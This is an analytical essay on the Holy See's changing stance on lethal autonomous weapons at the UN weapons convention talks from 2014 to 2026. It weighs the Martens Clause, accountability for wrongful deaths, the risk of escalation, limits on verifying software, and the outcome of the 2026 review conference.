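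Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that drones in Ukraine that could steer themselves through the last stretch of an attack hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for manually controlled drones. Arkin was right that machines can outperform people at part of the task under battlefield pressure. But a human operator still chose the target, so the figures do not measure whether a machine can tell a civilian from a combatant. Testing his larger claim would require comparing civilian deaths from machine-selected and human-selected attacks in similar fighting. Even if machines clearly killed fewer civilians, Asaro's objection would remain, because it does not depend on the number of deaths.

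### Whether the Martens Clause gives the moral objection legal force

Heyns told the meeting that autonomous weapons were exactly the situation the Martens Clause was designed for. If he was right, "humanity" and "public conscience" could be legal grounds against a weapon that passed the other tests. Melzer said the clause was not a binding rule, and Waxman said it imposed no additional requirements. The United States objected that if public opinion could outlaw weapons, the law would change whenever opinion did. The ICRC replied that the International Court of Justice had found the clause an effective way of dealing with fast-changing technology. In its statement to the *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), the United States accepted that the clause was "germane" but denied that it prohibited any particular weapon.

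Mauri makes the fullest legal case for the Holy See's side in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He served on the Holy See's delegation to later talks, so he is not neutral, but he sets out the opposing view fairly. The Martens Clause began as a deliberately vague compromise at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. Military powers wanted to be free to execute civilians who took up arms against an occupier, while smaller states wanted those civilians treated as combatants.

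Sceptics point out that nobody has ever outlawed a weapon based on the Martens Clause alone. Courts have used it to confirm or interpret other law, and when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons, many states denied that the clause was binding. Supporters reply that the clause lists humanity and public conscience in addition to established custom, and that these words would be redundant if it meant only custom. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, arguing that the clause lets a customary rule form with less state practice than usual if the conviction behind it is strong enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a similar view in 2000.

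Mauri goes further, concluding that humanity, as people now understand it, requires human deliberation in every use of lethal force against a person, and that the clause therefore already forbids killing by machine. This is hard to accept while states disagree openly. Even Cassese's reading requires a widely shared conviction, which the United States and Israel did not share. Mauri acknowledges that most governments and campaigners who cite the clause use it to argue for new law. He also concedes that soldiers have no legal duty to spare a lawful target, which leaves Tomasi's point about compassion with "at best a moral relevance".

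The clause has a better record as a reason to write a treaty. Human Rights Watch told the meeting that concern about the clause had largely driven the ban on blinding lasers. The mission was slow to use it, and Mauri dates its first express mention in the Holy See's statements on these weapons to August 2018. A ruling by an international court, or a declaration that included the states developing the weapons, would settle what the clause requires. A poll showing public disgust would not, though it would help a campaign.

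### Who answers for a wrongful death

Thilo Marauhn, a German international lawyer, told the meeting that accountability was mainly a question of command and control, not of technology. He said the decisive moment was "the launching of the attack", and that the programmer, commander or civilian supervisor would still be subject to the law. ICRAC objected that he was treating the launch as the final human decision, although the machine would make another decision afterwards. Australia asked what happens to a commander today when a guided weapon unexpectedly misses. This was a good question because armies already fire weapons that sometimes go wrong, and nobody says this creates an accountability gap.

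Tomasi had used that word two days before Marauhn spoke. By April 2015 he had moved much closer to Marauhn's view. In the address that Vatican Radio published, he said that responsibility would "clearly" fall on the authority that put the weapon into action. He now objected that the authority could always excuse itself by blaming bugs, design faults or scrambled communications. In its paper, the mission added that lawyers use technology as a screen in civilian cases too, and that the prospect of impunity might encourage targeted killings. It also quoted a Latin maxim that whoever acts through another is treated as having acted himself.

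The mission gave no reason for the change. Marauhn's argument may have influenced it, but the mission's own premises were enough to require the change. If only a person can be morally responsible, a machine cannot take responsibility away from the person who sends it out. When the mission spoke of a vacuum, it came close to giving commanders the excuse it wanted to deny them. The newer claim is easier to defend, but it is a weaker reason for a ban, because a problem of proof could be addressed in other ways, such as the recordings Heyns had suggested or a rule making commanders liable for malfunctions.

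Keeping records would not resolve one of Tomasi's objections. Under the principle of double effect, an act with both good and bad consequences is permissible only if the person acting intends the good ones, and Tomasi said that intention was hard to express in the terms of robotics. Marauhn could reply that the commander supplies the intention. But a commander who sends a weapon to find targets over a wide area intends a kind of attack, and may have had no intention about the particular person the weapon kills.

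Recent use of AI to suggest targets shows that it can be unclear who is to blame for a strike even when people approve it. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Israeli analysts used AI systems to help identify targets and then, according to the military, examined them independently with senior officers. An intelligence officer described a machine translation error that could have put innocent people on a target list and that the person checking it at first missed. If a strike had followed, the translation software, the checker and the approving officer would all have contributed to it. A court case over a wrongful killing will test Marauhn's position. He is right if judges hold the commander liable despite a plea of malfunction, but the mission's fear is justified if such pleas regularly succeed.

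### Whether the weapons make war likelier

Melzer accepted that autonomous weapons could reduce the attacker's risk but said that any other means of warfare could too. He added that states must settle their disputes peacefully in any case, and that governments were unlikely to let a machine decide whether to go to war. His comparison with other weapons is sound, and nothing in Tomasi's speech answers it. The rest of his reply is less convincing, because a legal duty to keep the peace does not guarantee that governments will keep it, and Tomasi feared reckless politicians, not machines declaring war. India thought it illogical to expect the few states with such an advantage not to use it.

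Anderson and colleagues note that the same features that protect soldiers and spare civilians may make force too easy to use. A government persuaded that a weapon kills fewer bystanders has one less reason to hesitate before using it.

In 2015 the mission also warned that small robots might cross borders during a crisis and provoke the other side to strike back. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot several of them down, and Poland called for consultations with its allies but did not retaliate. Nobody has shown that these drones selected their own targets, so the comparison is rough. Still, the incident suggests that unmanned incursions may be easier both to attempt and to tolerate, because no pilot dies.

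The war in Ukraine doesn't show whether autonomous weapons make states more willing to use force, because Russia invaded in 2022 with a large army, accepted enormous losses, and autonomous guidance spread only after the war had begun. Researchers would need to compare how often similar states used force before and after they acquired such weapons, while accounting for the fact that states expecting a war are the most likely to buy them. Government records showing that leaders approved an attack because no soldiers were at risk would be more persuasive than a correlation.

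### Acting before the weapons exist

China asked in 2014 how anyone could judge the legality of weapons that did not yet exist. Israel said nobody could foresee what they would look like in ten to thirty years, and Arkin warned that a ban could close off research before anyone knew whether the research would protect civilians. Heyns and the Japanese scholar Heigo Sato thought this uncertainty was the reason for precaution. The ICRC suggested that governments avoid the argument about science fiction and study existing weapons that select or attack targets with some autonomy.

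The blinding-laser precedent helps the case for precaution less than Tomasi supposed. As Anderson and colleagues point out, the laser protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. An inspector can look for such a design, but autonomy may come from software that an army could install in an ordinary drone overnight. That makes early action more urgent and harder to enforce.

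Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, made a forecast that has held up well. He told delegates that programmers were already writing the code that would let drones cope with lost communications, which he considered one of the two main reasons for removing the human from the loop. In Ukraine, jamming was a major reason for adopting drones that finish an attack without a radio link. Amoroso writes in *The Legality of Autonomous Weapons Systems Under International Humanitarian Law* that weapons able to select and engage targets by themselves are now technically feasible and that some are already in operation.

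It is therefore too late to act before any such weapon exists, and states that wait for certainty will be regulating equipment their armies rely on. Arkin's case for research first is also weaker, because armies are now adopting the technology in combat without the careful trials he wanted. The objection about enforcement remains, but it would lose most of its force if inspectors could reliably tell a drone that chooses its own targets from one that only follows an operator's choice. If they cannot, a ban would depend largely on states' good faith, which supporters of a ban found inadequate in Article 36 reviews.

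## What the Holy See wanted prohibited, and what became of it

At the May 2014 meeting, Tomasi said what machines must not do without specifying exactly what states should prohibit. Wareham nevertheless listed the Holy See, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt and Pakistan as the five states that "explicitly called for a ban" there.

### Whether the Holy See asked for a ban in 2014

Tomasi asked for "a multilateral approach to questioning" the development and use of autonomous weapons, but he did not explicitly call for a prohibition. He used neither "ban" nor "prohibit", and none of the four points he closed with for delegates to recognise was a prohibition. Egypt, by contrast, explicitly proposed prohibitions on acquiring, researching, developing, testing, deploying, transferring and using the weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 governments' positions.

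In substance, though, the campaign read him fairly. Tomasi said it was "imperative to act" before the technology spread, as states had done with the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which is almost entirely a prohibition. By citing that example and saying that humans must never leave the loop, he was in effect asking for a ban without calling it one. The laser protocol forbids states to use or transfer the weapons but not to develop or make them, and Tomasi did not say whether he wanted to go further. The campaign also had an interest in counting generously, since the Holy See was one of only five names on the list.

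Six months later he was no more specific. On 13 November, *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties* (Tomasi, 2014) covered three subjects and gave autonomous weapons one paragraph. Tomasi hoped that states would "eventually" decide on "the indispensable measures that are necessary", but named none. He could easily have chosen one from the chair's report on the May meeting, which had listed several options, from exchanging information to a moratorium on research or a pre-emptive ban.

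Tomasi's practical request was for a renewed mandate that would preserve "an official trace" of the statements, documents and debates. This was sensible because the May meeting had left only the chair's own summary, so a government could later play down what it had said there. The campaign wanted to go further and set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

Tomasi also wanted the CCW to take up the other two subjects, explosive weapons in towns and armed drones. He argued that a mandate on autonomous weapons did not excuse the parties from discussing drones, which were already spreading. He also said that his 2013 statement had dealt "exclusively" with drones, though its opening paragraph was about autonomous weapons. The parties held a second informal meeting on autonomous weapons in April 2015, but no separate meeting on drones.

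### Lethal force and loss of control

At that second meeting the mission finally said what it wanted states to prohibit. In the address that Vatican Radio published, Tomasi called it "wise to prohibit" lethal weapons that escape effective human control. He said the prohibition was "not so much concerned with the autonomy of these systems" as with the combination of lethal capacity and possible loss of control.

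The mission's ethics paper, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint, rules out giving lethal capacity to a weapon that could "by its own initiative, leave the parameters of action" that the responsible authority had set. The prohibition would also cover an automatic weapon that is not fully autonomous if it could escape its operators' control.

The mission also used an unusually narrow definition of "autonomous". Unlike Heyns, it reserved the word for a weapon that can innovate, by adopting behaviour that its user neither foresaw nor prescribed. In May 2014, France had similarly associated autonomy with unpredictable action and the capacity to adapt, and had excluded existing automated systems from its concerns. A narrow definition suits a country that wants to keep the weapons it has, but the Holy See had no such weapons to protect, and its reason for not using Heyns's broader definition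 is not obvious.

The Holy See gave three reasons for the prohibition. Two were the familiar arguments that autonomous weapons would blur responsibility and dehumanise war. The third, a political one, was that leaders dazzled by machines that act faster than they can might stop making decisions themselves, and the speed of the weapons would then determine military policy.

The paper's criterion would not prohibit a remotely piloted drone, because a person aims and fires it, and if the radio link fails it typically circles or flies home without attacking anything on its own. Tomasi's phrase about a possible loss of control is much broader, because an enemy can jam or hijack a drone, and he mentioned computer piracy himself. That wording would prohibit most armed drones. He had never asked for such a ban, even in the speech he devoted mainly to drones.

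A supervised ship-defence gun is harder to judge. It detects an incoming missile by radar and fires faster than a sailor could aim, while the crew watches and can switch it off. The mission would not have called the gun autonomous, because it follows fixed rules. It is less clear that the crew has effective control, since an off switch is of little use when a missile is seconds away. But the crew decides beforehand when to turn the gun on and which area it should cover. If those decisions count as control, the gun probably passes, but the mission did not say whether they do.

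Any reading of the prohibition the Holy See wanted would cover a weapon that rewrites its own targeting rules. Suppose such a weapon is sent to attack tanks and learns in combat that lorries near tanks often carry ammunition. It may add lorries to its targets without anyone deciding it should, and some of those lorries may be carrying refugees. A supervisor with an off switch would not help much, because they would no longer know what the weapon was targeting.

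The criterion gives the least guidance on a fourth kind of weapon, whose makers train it to recognise targets and then freeze its software before deployment. The weapon may still mistake a tractor for a tank because of a pattern in the training pictures that nobody noticed. The user would not foresee that mistake, but nobody foresees exactly when a heat-seeking missile will follow a flare either.

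### Whether anyone can guarantee what a program will do

Tomasi supported the prohibition with a claim about computer science. He said that nobody should use an armed robot without an assurance that it would never do anything its user had forbidden. He argued that such compliance was "never guaranteed, in an absolute way", however sophisticated the program, because of logical limitations known from the theory of algorithms. He did not name a theorem, but he was most likely referring to undecidability, which the mathematician Alan Turing established in 1936.

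No checker can read any weapon's program and always determine correctly whether it will ever fire on a forbidden target. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would fire on a forbidden target if the answer was "safe" and never fire if the answer was "unsafe", so the checker would be wrong either way. Turing's own proof concerned whether a program will ever stop running, and Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to practically every question about what programs compute.

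The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still verify particular programs. A program with no instruction to fire will never fire, and engineers can write more useful software in a form that makes proof possible. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. A weapon designer could place a small, proven program between the targeting software and the trigger to block every shot outside a mapped area, however erratic the targeting software was. Tomasi's conclusion therefore does not follow from the theorem.

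A weaker claim does hold up, which is that a proof about software depends on assumptions about the world, for instance that the hardware works and the satellite signal gives the weapon's true position. An enemy who fakes the signal can defeat the block without touching its code. The most important rule, the one protecting civilians, is also very hard to state in a provable form. A mapped boundary is a set of coordinates, but nobody has an exact definition of a civilian in terms of what a camera records. Tomasi added, almost in passing, that complex systems are vulnerable to bugs and piracy, which was a better argument than the one from logic.

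Taken literally, the claim would forbid almost all weapons that run on software. If every weapon needs an absolute guarantee and no program can have one, the ban would cover guided missiles, ships' guns, drone autopilots and any fighter aircraft that relies on computers to stay stable. The mission wrote that it is "fundamentally immoral" to use a weapon whose behaviour "we cannot completely control". Artillery shells, which can fall short, would not meet that standard, and neither would soldiers, whose behaviour nobody can guarantee.

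The mission cannot have meant this, because it accepted lethal weapons under human supervision. A more reasonable version would be based on how likely the weapon is to go wrong, how much harm it could do, and whether a person could stop it in time. That version needs a threshold, but the mission did not offer one.

### The three tests of 2016 and the four classes of 2017

In April 2016 Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, presented a working paper and asked states to act collectively to "prohibit the development and use" of autonomous weapons. He observed that governments had usually regulated weapons only after a tragedy, citing landmines and cluster munitions among other examples.

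The working paper replaced the absolute guarantee with three tests, all of which a weapon must pass for human control to be "significant". The first, supervision, requires that a person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time. The second, predictability, requires people to know everything the machine might do, even if they cannot say which it will do at a given moment. The third, the environment, requires them to know its boundaries, the people and objects inside them, and the events likely to occur. The mission illustrated the danger with an unarmed robot sent to repair a nuclear power plant. Even with a clearly marked perimeter, a robot that could reprogram itself might do something disastrous.

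These tests are an improvement because an engineer can at least begin to answer them. But the mission required the environment to be "perfectly circumscribed and known", and hardly any battlefield is, since the enemy tries to do the unexpected. Read strictly, the third test comes close to the general ban on software-run weapons that the 2015 argument implied, at least for weapons that select their own targets.

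The mission also argued that sophisticated weapons had failed to defeat enemies who fight in cities with simple methods, so autonomous weapons would not bring peace either. This may be true, but it applies equally to fighter aircraft and has little to do with whether a person or a machine selects the target.

In 2017 the Caritas in Veritate Foundation published de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's collection of these texts. Its main author, Dominique Lambert, classified robots by how much people control their programming, piloting and learning. A person has full control of a "controlled" robot. A "supervised" robot pilots itself, but a person can intervene. Nobody can intervene in the piloting of an "autonomous" robot, though people may still have written its program and know its possible behaviours. Lambert called a robot "innovative" if people have lost control of its programming or learning,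 even if someone can still intervene. He wanted states to ban innovative weapons.

The table applies the mission's successive standards to the three examples and to Israel's Harpy, the radar-hunting weapon on Heyns's list.

| Weapon | 2015 criterion | 2016 tests | 2017 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Passes, unless the risk of jamming or hijacking counts | Not an autonomous weapon | Controlled |
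| Supervised ship-defence gun | Passes if the crew has effective control | May fail on environment in crowded waters | Supervised |
| Harpy | Unclear: fixed rules, but no supervision after launch | Fails on supervision | Autonomous, but not innovative |
| Weapon that rewrites its targeting rules | Fails | Fails on predictability | Innovative |

The 2017 proposal to ban innovative weapons would not cover the Harpy, even though the Harpy selects its target without a human decision, which is what Tomasi had objected to in 2014. Elsewhere in the volume, de La Rochefoucauld writes that people cannot delegate vital decisions to objects. That principle would forbid any weapon that selects its own targets from attacking a manned radar. A diplomat who read the whole volume could not be sure which of these prohibitions the Holy See wanted.

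De La Rochefoucauld also writes that the mission had worked "from the beginning" for a mandate to negotiate a treaty banning LAWS. Tomasi's public statements of 2013 and 2014 did not ask for such a mandate, so if the mission was pressing for negotiations that early, it did so in private.

Lambert thought states could agree fairly easily to ban weapons that might turn on their owners, because no responsible government would want them. He thought it would be much harder to ban weapons that a government presents as its only defence against a swarm of enemy robots. His proposal has a serious weakness, then, because it concentrates on the weapons that armies have the best reasons to avoid.

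He also abandoned a common moral argument, that being killed by a robot is more degrading than being killed by a person, since he thought a pilot dropping napalm at low altitude showed just as little respect for human dignity. He objected instead that people would act without taking responsibility and that their actions would lose their human content. This avoids the objection about artillery crews, but his case then depends heavily on the argument about responsibility.

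### The Holy See's position in 2026

By 2024 the Holy See was asking for a binding treaty and, until states concluded one, a moratorium like the one Heyns had proposed. Pope Francis also called for a ban on the use of autonomous weapons in his address to the G7 summit that year, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

His successor, Leo XIV, returned to the subject on 30 October 2026, shortly before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026) reported that he urged the states due to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards a prohibition. Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026) quotes his warning against powerful systems "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". He was speaking of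 artificial intelligence in general, but the mission had raised the same concern in 2015.

The Holy See then submitted a working paper to the conference. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes its call for a moratorium on developing and using LAWS. As part of this, the Holy See wanted a specific prohibition on LAWS that target human beings or "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". According to InfoVaticana, it wanted a binding treaty to prohibit these two kinds and regulate the rest. It also revived its 2021 proposal for an international organisation for artificial intelligence.

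This changes the question from how a machine behaves to whom it attacks. A gun programmed to shoot anybody who enters a fenced strip of land might satisfy the 2015 criterion, because it never departs from its instructions, but the 2026 wording prohibits it if it shoots people autonomously. The ship-defence gun is also easier to classify than before, since it fires at missiles and, in open water, is unlikely to hit anybody.

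The clause on accidental casualties is stricter than the proportionality rule because it allows no expected civilian harm. It also refers to human casualties, not only civilian ones. An autonomous weapon sent to destroy a tank will probably kill the crew, and it is unclear whether the Holy See would call those deaths accidental or say the weapon was targeting people.

The new paper's argument from unpredictability is better than the one Tomasi had used. The Holy See warned that algorithms on opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and cause "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". Even if each side had verified its own software perfectly, neither could verify how the two would behave together, because enemies do not share their code.

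The ICRC had recommended a similar division into prohibited and regulated weapons in 2021, so the idea did not originate with the Holy See. In August 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, renewed a three-year-old joint appeal for prohibitions and restrictions. Silverman reports that they called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line".

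### The treaty talks at the end of 2026

The CCW had given the subject to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. The group approved its final report on 3 September 2026. Before the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

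ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. States failed to commit to binding rules, and Guterres missed the deadline he had set for starting treaty negotiations in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate".

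Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker text to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The Holy See therefore had neither the moratorium nor the treaty it wanted, and the parties had not agreed that the result of two more years of talks should be legally binding.

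### Whether the Holy See persuaded anyone

Support for a ban grew from five countries in May 2014, by the campaign's count, to 30 by August 2020, by Human Rights Watch's, although the 30 include China, which wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. The increase alone is little evidence of the Holy See's influence. Pakistan had proposed a ban in May 2013, before the Holy See made any public statement on the subject. Ecuador called for one as the first speaker on 13 May 2014, eight places ahead of Tomasi. The demand for meaningful human control, which Tomasi expressed in similar words, came from the British group Article 36.

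Religion at best partly explains which 30 countries were on the list. Half were Latin American, and most of those have large Catholic populations, which might suggest the Vatican's influence. But Italy, Poland, Portugal, Spain and the Philippines were not on the list, while Algeria, Egypt, Iraq and Pakistan were. Better evidence of influence would be a government that changed its position and cited the Holy See's arguments as a reason, or diplomatic papers showing that others adopted language the mission had drafted. No such evidence is known. De La Rochefoucauld describes the mission's participation through joint work with friendly governments, the ICRC and the campaign.

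Because the CCW operated by consensus, any state could block an agreement, however persuasive the Holy See's mission was. Human Rights Watch pointed to another route, a separate treaty like those that banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States could not veto such a treaty, but it would not bind them unless they joined.
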